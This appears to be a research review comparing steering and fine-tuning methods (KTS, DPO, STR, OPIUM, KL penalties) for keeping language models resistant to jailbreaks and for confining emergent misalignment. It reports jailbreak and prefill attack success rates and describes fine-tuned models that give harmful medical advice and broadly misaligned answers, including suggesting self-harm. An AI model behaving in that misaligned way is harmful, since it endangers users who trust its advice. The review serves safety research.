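More recent evidence favours prompts. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 ways of making two Gemma-2 models express a given concept in their answers. It averaged eleven measures of side effects, including fluency, knowledge, maths, social bias and resistance to jailbreaks. Any method that changed activations and expressed the concept more strongly than the main prompting method also caused larger side effects.

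In one comparison on the 2-billion-parameter model, a judge scored three properties of each answer from 0 to 2. The table gives the change from the unsteered model in English:

| Method | Expresses the concept | Relevance to the request | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for each concept by a language model | +0.96 | −0.11 | −0.01 |
| Fixed prompt with the concept filled in | +0.77 | −0.30 | −0.02 |
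| Vector from a difference of averages | +0.31 | −0.27 | −0.26 |

The vector, made with the same basic method that KTS uses, did worse than the tailored prompt in every column. The gap between the two prompts also shows how much wording matters. However, Yang and colleagues did not test KTS, and expressing a concept is a different task from resisting an attacker. The result gives reason to doubt that prompting is as weak as it looked in 2024, but it can't show whether prompting or KTS would work better against jailbreaks.

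### Training the model to refuse

The strongest baseline in the KTS experiments was the rank-128 LoRA that Stickland and colleagues trained to refuse harmful requests. They trained it with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the better answer in each pair relative to the worse one. Half of the pairs were answers to harmful requests from the dataset used to build the refusal vector. The other half came from ordinary UltraChat conversations, with GPT-4's answer as the better one and Llama's as the worse one.

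They also trained a rank-1 adapter on all the weight matrices in each layer, because adapting only keys and values worked poorly at that rank. They estimate that applying it separately to each request takes about 32 times as much computation as adding a vector, but far less than a rank-128 adapter. Finally, they merged each DPO adapter with the KTS adapter by adding both sets of weight changes to the model, without further training.

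| Model | k | MT-Bench | Jailbreak ASR (%) | Prefill ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, rank 128 | 0 | 6.43 | 14.3 | 78 |
| DPO, rank 128 | −0.125 | 6.17 | 13.4 | 80 |
| KTS + DPO, rank 128 | 0 | 6.57 | 16.2 | 82 |
| KTS + DPO, rank 128 | −0.125 | 6.30 | 13.5 | 76 |
| DPO, rank 1 | 0 | 6.20 | 12.9 | 76 |
| DPO, rank 1 | −0.125 | 6.01 | 7.7 | 72 |
| KTS + DPO, rank 1 | 0 | 6.31 | 13.8 | 80 |
| KTS + DPO, rank 1 | −0.125 | 6.10 | 10.6 | 72 |

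The unsteered rank-128 DPO model scored 6.43 on MT-Bench, the same as KTS at k = −0.5. Its jailbreak ASR was 14.3%, compared with 17.7% for KTS, and its prefill ASR was 78%, compared with 88%. So at equal quality, the much shorter preference training made the model safer than KTS training followed by steering did.

Merging helped only a little more. With steering at k = −0.125, the merged rank-128 model had almost the same jailbreak ASR as the DPO model alone, stopped two more prefill attacks and scored 0.13 higher on MT-Bench. But the DPO model without steering scored another 0.13 higher, though its jailbreak ASR was 14.3% rather than 13.5%. Given the noise, it is unclear whether the combination beats DPO alone.

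The rank-1 adapters were safer but gave worse answers. As before, adding KTS to them raised quality by about 0.1 points, but under steering it also raised jailbreak ASR from 7.7% to 10.6%. Both merged models were also easier to jailbreak than the corresponding DPO models without steering. One possible reason is that DPO makes the model cautious partly along the same direction as the refusal vector, since the two share their data. An adapter that dampens that vector would then also dampen some of the caution DPO had added. However, the unsteered KTS model is no easier to jailbreak than the original, so this explanation remains a guess.

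Stickland and colleagues conclude that steering vectors are useful on top of LoRA fine-tuning but do not replace it. The benefit was limited even in the LoRA models, where steering more strongly than k = −0.125 did not lower ASR any further. However, steering is more flexible than DPO, which needs new training data and a new training run for each new behaviour.

### The claim that KTS prevents 44% of jailbreaks

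Stickland and colleagues write in their abstract that their best method prevents 44% of jailbreak attacks while keeping answers almost as helpful as the original model's. The 44% figure does not appear among the results in the June 2024 version of the paper. The original model's jailbreak attack success rate is 20.3%, so a 44% reduction would lower it to about 11.4%.

| Model | k | Reduction in jailbreak ASR | Change in MT-Bench |
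|---|---|---|---|
| KTS | −0.5 | 13% | −1.5% |
| KTS | −0.75 | 13% | −21% |
| KTS + DPO, rank 128 | −0.125 | 33% | −3.5% |
| KTS + DPO, rank 1 | −0.125 | 48% | −6.6% |

The paper is also inconsistent about which method the 44% figure describes. In the introduction, Stickland and colleagues pair it with a loss of only 1.5% on MT-Bench. That loss matches both KTS alone at k = −0.5, which prevented 13% of the jailbreaks, and the rank-128 DPO model without KTS or steering, which prevented 30%. In the conclusion, they credit the 44% to KTS combined with DPO. The rank-1 combination comes closest to 44%, but it lost more than four times as much quality as they claim in the introduction.

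The figure may be left over from an earlier round of experiments. Stickland and colleagues repeat it in the abstract of the workshop version from later in 2024. The published tables support 13% for KTS alone and about a third for the rank-128 combination.

### Steering against sycophancy

The jailbreak results come from a single refusal vector. To see whether the same adapter would work for another behaviour, Stickland and colleagues steered the adapted model against sycophancy without further training. They used multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions from TruthfulQA, with the user suggesting a randomly chosen answer to each. The sycophancy vector came from 40 separate examples, each contrasting an answer that follows the user's suggestion with a correct one.

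| Model | k | Follows suggestion (%) | Correct, with suggestion (%) | Correct, no suggestion (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 71 | 28 | 35 | 6.53 |
| Original | −1 | 41 | 37 | 37 | 6.45 |
| Original | −1.5 | 28 | 33 | 33 | 6.13 |
| Original with system prompt | 0 | 56 | 34 | 34 | 6.45 |
| Original with system prompt | −1 | 18 | 32 | 31 | 6.33 |
| Original with system prompt | −1.5 | 9 | 23 | 24 | 6.10 |
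| KTS | 0 | 68 | 28 | 38 | 6.63 |
| KTS | −1 | 35 | 41 | 44 | 6.61 |
| KTS | −1.5 | 22 | 39 | 38 | 6.24 |

At k = −1, the KTS model followed the user's suggestion 35% of the time, compared with 41% for the original model, and answered 41% of the questions correctly, compared with 37%. It also did better on every measure at k = −1.5. Steering kept its effect here too. These results are the best evidence that KTS works on new vectors, because the training vectors were unrelated to agreeing with users.

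The adapter's benefit to general answer quality is much less clear. At k = −1, the original model lost only 0.08 points on MT-Bench, so there was almost no loss to prevent. At k = −1.5, it lost 0.40 points and the KTS model lost 0.39 from its own unsteered score, so the KTS model already had nearly all of its lead at that strength before steering. Its advantage in this experiment was in the TruthfulQA answers.

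Part of that advantage may have little to do with sycophancy, because the steered KTS model also did better when the user suggested nothing, at 44% correct against 38% without steering. The vector contrasts correct answers with suggested ones, so it may partly encode correctness. A lower rate of following suggestions is also not always better, because the suggestions are random and a model that ignored them would still sometimes agree. A rate as low as 9% may mean the model is avoiding whatever the user proposes.

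The system prompt in this test asked the model to use its own judgement. It reduced sycophancy less than steering did, but it lowered the MT-Bench score by only 0.08 points, while the two suspicious prompts had lowered it by 2 to 3 points. This supports the view that the wording of those prompts caused much of the drop.

Stickland and colleagues say in their conclusion that steering the KTS model reduces the preference for user-suggested answers by 45%. This does not match the table either, where the reduction relative to the unsteered original model is 51% at k = −1 and 69% at k = −1.5. Steering the original model at k = −1 already gives a 42% reduction, so most of the effect comes from the vector.

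### Newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the KTS experiment on a newer model. Yang and colleagues cite it only as evidence that steering has side effects. JacoDuToit's experiment on Qwen2.5-7B was meant to block steering, so it does not count as a replication.

*Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports a related result with sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite a model's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. After LoRA tuning, steering a feature raised the probability of texts with that feature more than it did in the base model, and did not raise the probability of other texts. This suggests that an adapter can make steering more precise. However, the test used the probabilities of ready-made texts and did not measure the quality of the answers a steered model writes.

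The size of the benefit on current models is therefore unknown. It could well be smaller, since Braun and colleagues found that steering damages the output of larger models less, which leaves less quality for an adapter to save. *STR* tests newer models, from the Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 families, but it uses a different kind of adapter and doesn't compare it with KTS.

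## Can training name both the behaviour to steer and the behaviour to protect?

Supervised Transcoder Replacement (STR) replaces one layer of a model with a trained substitute. One part of its loss rewards the target behaviour while steering is on, and another penalises changes to a protected behaviour under the same steering. Yu, Liu and colleagues introduced the method in *STR* in September 2026 and used it to steer three models towards corrigibility, the willingness to accept changes to oneself. They protected the refusal of harmful requests, which steering can weaken even when it targets another behaviour.

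The protection worked well on two Gemma models and less well on Llama. With steering vectors fitted only to the target behaviour, STR lowered the attack success rate on unseen harmful requests from 42.46% to 14.42% on Gemma-3-4B, from 34.97% to 12.91% on Gemma-3-12B, and from 20.37% to 15.36% on Llama-3.1-8B. However, some of the target behaviour also appeared in the models without any steering, and the published tests do not measure general answer quality.

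### Training only the vector

A simpler method, which STR uses as one of its baselines, leaves the model alone and trains the steering vector on both behaviours. Aravindan, Rastogi and colleagues (2026), in *OPIUM*, start from an ordinary vector v_A, made from a difference of averages. They then search for a vector v that has the same effect as v_A on benign prompts and no effect on harmful ones, by minimising

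loss = ‖h(v) − h(v_A)‖² on benign prompts + λ ‖h(v) − h(0)‖² on harmful prompts

Here h(v) is the activation at the last token of the prompt, usually a few layers after the one where v enters, and h(0) is that activation without steering. λ sets the weight of the harmful-prompt term. After each step, OPIUM rescales v to the length of v_A, because otherwise the optimiser could reduce the harmful-prompt term by shrinking the vector. The search uses 32 prompts of each kind and takes minutes on one GPU. OPIUM compares activations, so it does not directly limit the KL divergence between the output distributions.

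On Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary corrigibility vector raised ASR from 28.7% to 45.0% on 320 harmful requests. Aravindan and colleagues report that OPIUM brought ASR below the unsteered level in all their evaluations, but on Qwen this depends on where they compare the activations. With λ at 15, ASR was 28.4% when they compared at layer 22, 26.6% at layer 24, 32.2% at layer 26 and 34.1% at the final output. A rate near 28% on 320 requests has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points, so even the lowest of these is not clearly below the unsteered rate. The result was stronger on Llama-3.1-8B, where ASR fell from 25.6% without steering to between 16.9% and 19.7%, depending on the layer. Aravindan and colleagues have no principled rule for choosing the layer.

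They also applied OPIUM to a refusal vector, the kind of steering KTS was designed for. The new vector should match v_A on harmful prompts and do nothing on benign ones. The benign prompts were 318 harmless requests that models tend to refuse by mistake.

| Model | Benign requests answered in full (%) | ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, unsteered | 56.29 | 32.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, refusal vector | 38.36 | 14.06 |
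| Qwen2.5-7B, OPIUM | 61.32 | 27.50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, unsteered | 43.71 | 25.31 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, refusal vector | 38.99 | 15.31 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, OPIUM | 41.01 | 20.31 |

On Qwen, OPIUM removed the unwanted refusals but kept only 5 of the about 18 points of safety gain. On Llama, it kept half of the safety gain, and its improvement on benign requests was only 2 points, which could be chance. These figures count refusals and do not measure answer quality, so they cannot be compared with the KTS results.

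### What is a transcoder?

STR changes the layer that receives the steering vector. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, so steering that pushes on it to change one behaviour will disturb others. Yu and colleagues therefore want a layer whose internal units overlap less.

A transcoder is a network that imitates one of the model's feed-forward layers, also called MLP layers, using many more internal units, of which only a few are active at a time. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, define it by two equations. For a layer input x,

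z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

output = W_dec z + b_dec

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each entry of z is the activation of one feature, and each feature adds its own fixed vector, a column of W_dec, to the output. Training minimises the squared distance between this output and the real layer's output, plus a penalty on the sum of the entries of z, which keeps most features at zero. Because a transcoder predicts the layer's output from the layer's input, it can replace the layer. A sparse autoencoder has the same form but reproduces its own input.

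The transcoder's imitation is imperfect. To measure the error, Dunefsky and colleagues put the transcoder into the model and recorded how much worse the model became at predicting the next token. *Gemma Scope* (2024) reports that on Gemma 2B, this decline was larger for transcoders than for sparse autoencoders on the same layers' outputs. STR therefore has to preserve the model's performance both with and without steering.

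STR replaces one layer near the middle of each network. The transcoder has 65,536 features in the Gemma models and 131,072 in Llama. Llama's activations have 4,096 entries, so its transcoder has about 1.07 billion trainable parameters, 16 times as many as the KTS adapter for Llama-2-chat-7b.

This design needs transcoder features to overlap less than neurons do, but it is not certain that they do. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found that in the later layers of Gemma 3 models, more than half of all feature activations came from features that closely copy a single neuron. On Gemma 3 4B, they also built a simpler replacement for the layer, which keeps only its most active neurons and adds a small trained correction. The model's outputs had a lower KL divergence from the original model's with this replacement than with a transcoder. Applying STR's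 losses to the original layer would show whether the transcoder itself matters, but Yu and colleagues report neither this experiment nor steering in a plain transcoder trained only to imitate the layer.

### The three losses

Before this training begins, Yu and colleagues select the 256 features that best separate corrigible examples from contrasting ones. Steering acts only on these features. An auxiliary vector u assigns each of them a push, and an optimiser adjusts u and the transcoder together while the rest of the model stays frozen. The loss is an unweighted sum:

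loss = target loss with steering on + forward KL on protected prompts with steering on + forward KL with steering off

The target loss uses questions with two answers, one corrigible and one not. Let U be the probability of the corrigible answer divided by the total probability of both answers, averaged over both orders of the answers. The loss is −ln U, so raising U from 0.73 to 0.84 lowers it from 0.31 to 0.17.

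For the protected behaviour, the original model first answers harmful requests from *SALAD-Bench* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024). Training then compares the steered model's next-token distribution with the original's at up to 128 tokens of each answer. The loss averages the forward KL over each answer and then over the requests, so longer answers do not get more weight.

The third term is the same comparison with steering off, averaged over the corrigibility questions, the harmful requests and general instruction text from Alpaca, a public dataset.

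### Why discard the auxiliary vector?

The auxiliary vector exposes the transcoder to steering during training. Without it, the transcoder would learn only to imitate an unsteered layer. After training, Yu and colleagues freeze the transcoder, set u aside and fit a new vector on the same 256 features with whatever steering method the developer prefers. Because the transcoder is meant to supply the protection, even a method with no protection term of its own should benefit.

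Fitting a new vector also tests whether the protection extends beyond u, but the test is weak because the new vectors target the same behaviour and use the same features. There are also no results for u itself, which might work as well as the new vectors.

The equations for Llama put a limit on what the transcoder can contribute. Its transcoder keeps the 128 strongest features for each token, and steering then adds kv to the selected features. The layer's output becomes

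W_dec (z + kv) + b_dec = W_dec z + b_dec + k W_dec v

The last term is the same for every text. It enters the model at the same point as an ordinary steering vector, and Yu and colleagues scale it to the same length. Steering the Llama replacement is therefore ordinary steering in a different direction, and any protection must come either from that direction or from changes that are present even without steering. A developer could add W_dec v to the original model and leave out the transcoder. If this worked equally well, STR on Llama would just be a complicated way to find a better steering vector.

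The Gemma transcoders behave differently because their features cannot fall below zero. If steering pushes one feature up by 2 and another down by 2, only the upward push has an effect on a text where both features are inactive. On a text where the second feature has an activation of 3, it drops to 1 and both pushes have an effect. The same vector can thus act differently on a corrigibility question and a harmful request, which may partly explain why STR helped more on Gemma. But the cut-off at zero can also make the actual push weaker than the nominal one, and a weaker push would do less harm in any model.

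### How the training differs from KL-then-steer

| | KTS | STR |
|---|---|---|
| Trained part | LoRA in the attention layers | Transcoder in place of one feed-forward layer |
| Vectors used in training | Many, drawn at random with either sign | One, learned for the target behaviour |
| Reward for the target behaviour | None | Yes |
| KL with steering on | Reverse, on ordinary chat | Forward, on harmful requests |
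| KL with steering off | Reverse, on ordinary chat | Forward, on questions, harmful requests and general text |

As Stickland and colleagues acknowledge, the KTS loss favours weakening the vector's effect on any behaviour. In STR, a transcoder that cancelled every vector would leave the target loss at its unsteered level, so training favours keeping steering effective. However, STR is less general. One KTS adapter worked for both refusal and sycophancy vectors, whereas STR trains its replacement for a particular target, and nobody has tested an STR model with a vector for anything else.

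The two methods also protect different things while steering is on. KTS compares the models on ordinary chat, where a user would notice falling quality. When steering is on, STR makes its comparison only on harmful requests. It uses ordinary text only when steering is off, so its loss does not directly penalise the steered model for garbling a recipe or getting a sum wrong.

Forward KL is more practical here because the original model has to generate the answers only once, but it isn't clearly the better penalty for lost refusals. If the original model begins with "Sorry" 99% of the time and steering lowers this to 50%, with "Sure" as the only alternative, forward KL at that token is 0.64 nats and reverse KL is 1.61 nats. Forward KL becomes stricter only when steering makes the refusal very unlikely. Yu and colleagues do not compare the two directions.

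### Results on unseen harmful requests

The test set combines 1,073 requests from HarmBench, AdvBench and StrongREJECT, which Yu and colleagues kept out of training. They grouped the requests into 481 clusters with similar intent and gave each cluster equal weight. The language model Qwen3-8B judged whether each answer fulfilled the request. They measured corrigibility as U on 716 separate two-choice questions. All steering used strength 2.

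The three steering methods were the difference of averages, a vector optimised only for the target loss ("target-only" in the table), and OPIUM. Each difference compares the STR model with the original under the same steering method, and the brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Method | ASR, original (%) | ASR, STR (%) | Difference in ASR | Difference in U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
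| Gemma-3-4B | Averages | 45.85 | 14.49 | −31.36 [−35.81, −26.91] | −0.77 [−2.14, +0.61] |
| Gemma-3-4B | Target-only | 42.46 | 14.42 | −28.04 [−31.93, −24.21] | −0.16 [−1.50, +1.17] |
| Gemma-3-4B | OPIUM | 38.85 | 13.83 | −25.02 [−28.71, −21.45] | −1.32 [−2.69, +0.11] |
| Gemma-3-12B | Averages | 32.77 | 12.29 | −20.48 [−24.16, −16.88] | +2.67 [+1.46, +3.93] |
| Gemma-3-12B | Target-only | 34.97 | 12.91 | −22.06 [−25.49, −18.79] | +2.12 [+0.93, +3.36] |
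| Gemma-3-12B | OPIUM | 26.33 | 12.36 | −13.98 [−16.96, −11.05] | +2.74 [+1.54, +3.99] |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Averages | 25.82 | 14.41 | −11.41 [−14.30, −8.67] | −0.91 [−1.52, −0.30] |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Target-only | 20.37 | 15.36 | −5.00 [−7.20, −2.91] | +10.64 [+9.15, +12.13] |
| Llama-3.1-8B | OPIUM | 17.41 | 16.54 | −0.86 [−2.79, +1.02] | −0.57 [−1.07, −0.05] |

Without steering, the original models had an ASR of 11.44% for Gemma-3-4B, 10.92% for Gemma-3-12B and 17.16% for Llama. Steering the STR models thus kept refusals close to the level of the unsteered original models, and ASR on Llama was slightly below its unsteered level.

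STR did not clearly improve OPIUM's safety on Llama, where the interval includes zero and U fell slightly. OPIUM had already kept ASR near its unsteered level there, so STR had little room to lower it. OPIUM did much worse on the Gemma models. Yu and colleagues compared activations at only one layer per model, and the Qwen results suggest that another layer might have worked better. On Gemma-3-4B, STR left U about the same for all three methods. On Llama, STR made the difference-of-averages vector safer but slightly weakened its effect on the target.

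The 10.64-point rise in U on Llama overstates the benefit of STR because it is measured from a vector that had failed. The target-only vector was meant only to raise U, but in the original Llama it lowered U from 76.71% to 74.10%. With STR, the target-only vector reached 84.73%, which is 1.58 points above the 83.15% that the difference of averages reached in the original Llama.

On each Gemma replacement, the three methods perform almost equally: U differs by at most 0.3 points and ASR by at most 0.7. They differed much more in the original models, so the transcoder and its 256 features seem to determine most of the result in the STR models, whichever method fits the vector.

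The training data may include some of the AdvBench test questions. Li and colleagues list 359 AdvBench questions in SALAD-Bench, and Yu and colleagues do not mention removing them. This overlap cannot explain the whole effect, because on HarmBench alone the ASR for the target-only vector on Gemma-3-4B fell from 53.89% to 29.72%, not far above the unsteered 25.42%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded came from HarmBench, while ASR with this vector was about 2% on AdvBench and StrongREJECT.

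### The target behaviour appears without steering

The off-state term should make the unsteered STR model behave like the original. On harmful requests it does, since unsteered ASR changed by less than one point in every model. On the corrigibility questions, the models moved towards the target. These are the values of U, in per cent, with and without the target-only vector:

| Model | Original, unsteered | Original, steered | STR, unsteered | STR, steered |
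|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 77.11 | 79.74 | 78.50 | 79.57 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 73.15 | 82.02 | 78.19 | 84.13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.71 | 74.10 | 79.25 | 84.73 |

The STR version of Gemma-3-12B scored 5 points higher than the original before steering. Yu and colleagues measure every gain from the original unsteered model, so the 11-point gain they report for steering the STR model includes those 5 points. Steering added 5.9 points to the STR model's own unsteered score, compared with 8.9 points for the original model. For Gemma-3-4B, the corresponding gains are 1.1 and 2.6 points. There are no confidence intervals for the unsteered shift, but it is in the same direction in all three models and also appears on the development questions.

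The shift is largest on questions about changes that would make the model less helpful, honest and harmless, where unsteered U in Gemma-3-12B rose from 46.38% to 55.32%. A developer who installs this replacement therefore gets a model more willing to accept such changes, even if they never switch steering on.

A rough calculation shows how the penalty can allow this. Suppose the original model gives the corrigible answer to a question a probability of 0.46, and training raises it to 0.55 both with and without steering. The target loss falls by ln(0.55/0.46), or about 0.18 nats. The forward KL without steering rises by about 0.016 nats at the answer token, but only a third of this counts because the off-state term averages over three datasets. The fall in the target loss is therefore more than 30 times the rise in the penalty. A larger weight on the off-state term would reduce this ratio,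 but all the published results use equal weights.

### What remains untested

Yu and colleagues report no tests of general knowledge, reasoning or fluency, with or without steering. As in the KTS experiments, a low ASR could reflect either clear refusals or broken text. The off-state comparison on Alpaca makes severe damage unlikely while steering is off, but it provides little evidence about ordinary answers while steering is on. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) gives a reason to test those answers. Its steering strengths were chosen to limit losses on three named benchmarks, including MMLU, but they could still harm abilities that those benchmarks do not cover.

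The same study found that a vector's effect on the target does not always carry over cleanly to open-ended answers. STR trains and tests corrigibility on two-choice questions, so the transcoder might respond to the vector on such questions but hardly at all in conversation.

Using a single steering strength also weakens the comparison. In the original Gemma-3-4B, the target-only vector raised U by less than 3 points while ASR almost quadrupled, so strength 2 may be a poor choice for that model. A weaker vector might have kept much of the small gain while reducing safety far less. Plotting ASR against U over a range of strengths, for both the original and the replacement, would show how much STR improves the trade-off.

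The baselines do not include KTS, and the two methods' published results share no model, target or measure of quality. A direct comparison could train a KTS adapter on Gemma-3-12B, steer the KTS and STR versions towards corrigibility to the same U, and then measure ASR and MT-Bench. KTS might do poorly on ASR because its training on ordinary chat does nothing specific to protect refusals, and STR might do poorly on MT-Bench because its training does nothing specific to protect ordinary chat.

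## Can a KL penalty keep a trained adapter's effects narrow?

In KTS and STR, training prepares a model for a steering vector. A developer can also train an adapter, or a single vector, to produce the new behaviour directly, and use a KL penalty to stop that behaviour from spreading to other subjects. This worked in experiments with bad medical advice, where the model gave harmful answers about medicine and normal answers elsewhere. When the researchers removed the penalty and continued training, the harmful behaviour spread to other subjects. A KL penalty can also block learning that the developer wants, and its effects depend heavily on the text used to compare the trained model with the original.

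### The loss and the switched-off adapter

Training minimises

loss = task loss on the training examples + λ KL( adapted model || original model ) on other prompts

The task loss is usually cross-entropy, the average of −ln P over the tokens of the example answers, which falls as the adapted model gives those answers more probability. The coefficient λ sets how heavily changes on other prompts are penalised relative to the task loss. With λ = 0, training is ordinary fine-tuning. KTS has no task loss because its adapter is supposed to leave ordinary answers unchanged.

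The penalty needs the original model's probabilities on the same text, but this doesn't require keeping a second copy of the model in memory. The training program can leave out the LoRA term BA for one forward pass and get exactly the original distribution. No gradient flows through this pass, so its output is a fixed reference. *Cross-Modal Forgetting and Transfer in Unified Multimodal Post-Training* (Colasurdo, Slobozhan and colleagues, 2026) reports that this roughly doubles the forward computation. The same method works for a trained vector, which the program leaves out during the reference pass.

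### Confining bad medical advice

Fine-tuning on a narrow fault can make a model misbehave much more widely. After training on insecure code, a model may suggest self-harm when asked an everyday question. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and experts in a pre-registered survey failed to predict it. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) asked why models learn the general fault when the data contain only a narrow one. The figures here come from the project's early experiments, so the published ones may differ.

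A 48-layer chat model fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of subtly bad medical advice gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions. It also gave misaligned answers to general questions about 40% of the time.

The first attempt to confine the misalignment to medical advice was to mix good advice on other subjects into the training data. The model still became broadly misaligned when bad medical advice made up only a sixth of the data. Diluting the bad advice to 1:12 removed the broad misalignment, but the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time, so it had hardly learned the task.

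A KL penalty worked much better. For each medical example, GPT-4o wrote a parallel one in another domain, such as finance, with a correct and an incorrect answer. The KL term penalised differences between the adapted model and the original on a mix of both. Including the incorrect answers probably helped, because a broadly misaligned model would differ most from the original in how it continues bad advice. With the penalty, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time but gave no misaligned answers to the general questions.

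Soligo and colleagues did this with a rank-1 LoRA, a rank-32 LoRA and a single steering vector, all at layer 24. The steering vector is the most surprising case because it adds the same term whatever the text. It can still affect mainly medical questions because later layers process the sum of the vector and the activation, so their response to the vector can depend on the subject.

With a smaller KL penalty weight, λ, some models gave no misaligned answers at first but became broadly misaligned when Soligo and colleagues multiplied the trained parameters by a larger factor. These models had learned the general fault too weakly for an ordinary evaluation to detect. With a larger λ, scaling up the parameters no longer produced broad misalignment, and the researchers used only these models as their narrow solutions. The best narrow vector needed λ = 1,000,000.

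### Why training favours the general fault

To see why the narrow solution needs a penalty, the researchers compared narrow and general solutions of each type. They measured efficiency by scaling the trained parameters by a range of factors and recording the loss on the medical data each time. The general solutions reached a lower loss, typically with smaller parameters.

They measured stability by mixing noise into the parameters:

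x' = √(1 − ε²) x + εy

Here x is the trained vector or matrix, y is noise at right angles to it, and ε sets the amount of noise. At ε = 0.6, for example, x' keeps 80% of x. At every noise level, the loss rose more for the narrow solution than for the general one.

The general solution's lower loss is to be expected, because the narrow solution had to satisfy an additional penalty, and without it an optimiser can always do at least as well on the medical data. The differences in size and stability are more informative, because they suggest that the model already has an effective direction for general misalignment. Soligo and colleagues also found that different fine-tuned models converge on the same linear representation of general misalignment.

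The researchers suggest that the narrow solution may have a higher loss because it must detect medical questions and sometimes fails. Cross-entropy penalises such failures heavily. For example, a generally misaligned model that gave the harmful token a probability of 0.90 on every training question would have a loss of 0.105 nats. A narrow model might give that token 0.92 on the 95% of questions it detects as medical and 0.05 on the rest. Its average loss would be 0.229 nats, although it does better on nearly every question. The researchers had not tested this explanation at that stage.

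To test whether narrow misalignment lasts, researchers trained a model to be narrowly misaligned, then removed the KL penalty and continued training on the same medical data. The steering vector and the LoRAs all reverted to general misalignment. Conversely, adding the penalty to a generally misaligned model eventually made its misalignment narrow. The penalty therefore keeps misalignment narrow only while training continues under it, and a developer who later fine-tunes the adapter without it could undo this effect.

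Other work on emergent misalignment partly supports this account. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried to reach different solutions by changing the learning schedule. They found no strong run that was better aligned in general at a similar or lower training loss, so changing the schedule does not seem to replace the penalty.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few well-behaved examples seemed to remove misalignment almost at once, but that most of this effect came from differences in response length. Once response lengths were equal, the models could again switch between misaligned and aligned behaviour. How readily a model reverts may therefore depend on superficial features of the data. Soligo and colleagues kept their medical and non-medical examples similar in structure, which should reduce this problem but may not remove it.

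### A penalty on the training data itself

A company that lets customers fine-tune its models cannot always tell which other subjects a fault might spread to. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests a KL penalty that needs no prompts beyond the customer's training data. The penalty compares the adapted and original models on that data, so it acts on the same tokens as the task loss.

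They trained rank-32 LoRAs on Qwen2.5-7B with harmful examples from four domains: code, law, medicine and security. Besides KL, they tested these methods:

- LDIFS penalises the squared distance between the two models' activations.
- Preventative steering adds an "evil" vector to the activations during training and removes it afterwards.
- Inoculation prompting tells the model during training, in the system prompt, that it is an evil assistant.
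- Interleaving adds harmless instruction data, here 5% of the size of the training set.
- Interleaving++ chooses that 5% by comparing an aligned model with deliberately misaligned ones. It picks answers that the misaligned models find much less probable and leaves out refusals.

GPT-4o-mini judged the answers to general questions and to held-out questions from the training domain. These are averages over the four domains, calculated from the published results:

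| Method | Misaligned, general questions (%) | Incoherent, general questions (%) | Misaligned, training domain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 18.8 | 18.1 | 35.7 |
| KL penalty, λ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 19.2 |
| LDIFS | 18.8 | 17.8 | 36.0 |
| Preventative steering | 0.8 | 4.1 | 22.8 |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5 | 14.0 | 34.6 |
| Interleaving | 2.2 | 18.5 | 35.5 |
| Interleaving++ | 1.0 | 13.4 | 36.3 |

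Kaczér and colleagues count a high figure in the last column as a success, because it means the model learned what the customer taught it. The KL penalty cut broad misalignment by 90 to 92% in every domain and kept the answers coherent, but nearly halved the behaviour in the training domain. Soligo and colleagues saw no such loss, probably in large part because their penalty applied only outside medicine.

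Kaczér and colleagues judge Interleaving++ the best method overall, since it prevented nearly all the broad misalignment without weakening the narrow behaviour. But its answers were incoherent about ten times as often as those from KL training, so a provider that cares most about coherent answers might prefer KL training. Each figure comes from a single training run.

### What did the penalty cost on harmless tasks?

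A provider would have to apply its chosen method to every customer, including those with harmless data. Kaczér and colleagues tested the effect on harmless training using algebra problems in which the operators change meaning, so a plus sign might stand for multiplication. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model solved 30 to 38% of these problems. With the KL penalty, it solved 0 to 1%, the same as before training. The penalty did not hurt performance on ordinary algebra.

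This failure is more extreme than the coefficient suggests. If the original model gives the right token a probability of 0.001, and the two losses average over the same tokens, the total loss at λ = 0.1 is lowest when that probability rises to about 0.97, so the penalty should barely hinder learning. But if a program sums the KL over 20 tokens and averages the task loss, the effective coefficient is 2, and the best probability is only about 0.1. Kaczér and colleagues' main text does not specify whether the KL is summed or averaged. Because the effective coefficient depends on this choice, λ = 0.1 here cannot be compared directly with λ = 1,000,000 in the medical experiments.

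On a more realistic task, the penalty did not reduce accuracy. The model had to answer questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers, by copying words from a passage. It got none right before training, 41.6% after ordinary fine-tuning and 44.6% with the KL penalty, and the improvement recurred in repeated runs. The original model may already give the right words some probability because they appear in the passage, whereas it would almost never give the answers that the altered algebra requires.

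The third test used reinforcement learning on school maths problems with Qwen2.5-3B. Accuracy rose from 66.3% to 90.7% without a KL penalty and to 87.7% with one, averaged over three runs. Adding batches of harmless instruction data did not reduce accuracy. The penalty therefore reduces task performance most when the task requires outputs that are very improbable under the original model, and a developer may not know in advance whether it does.

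### Preventative steering

Preventative steering adds a vector during training to influence what an adapter learns. Each activation h at the chosen layer becomes h + αe, where e is the vector for an unwanted trait. The model then already shows the trait, so training is less likely to build it into the adapter. After training, the developer removes the vector and keeps the adapter. KTS also trains an adapter under steering, but the developer keeps steering afterwards.

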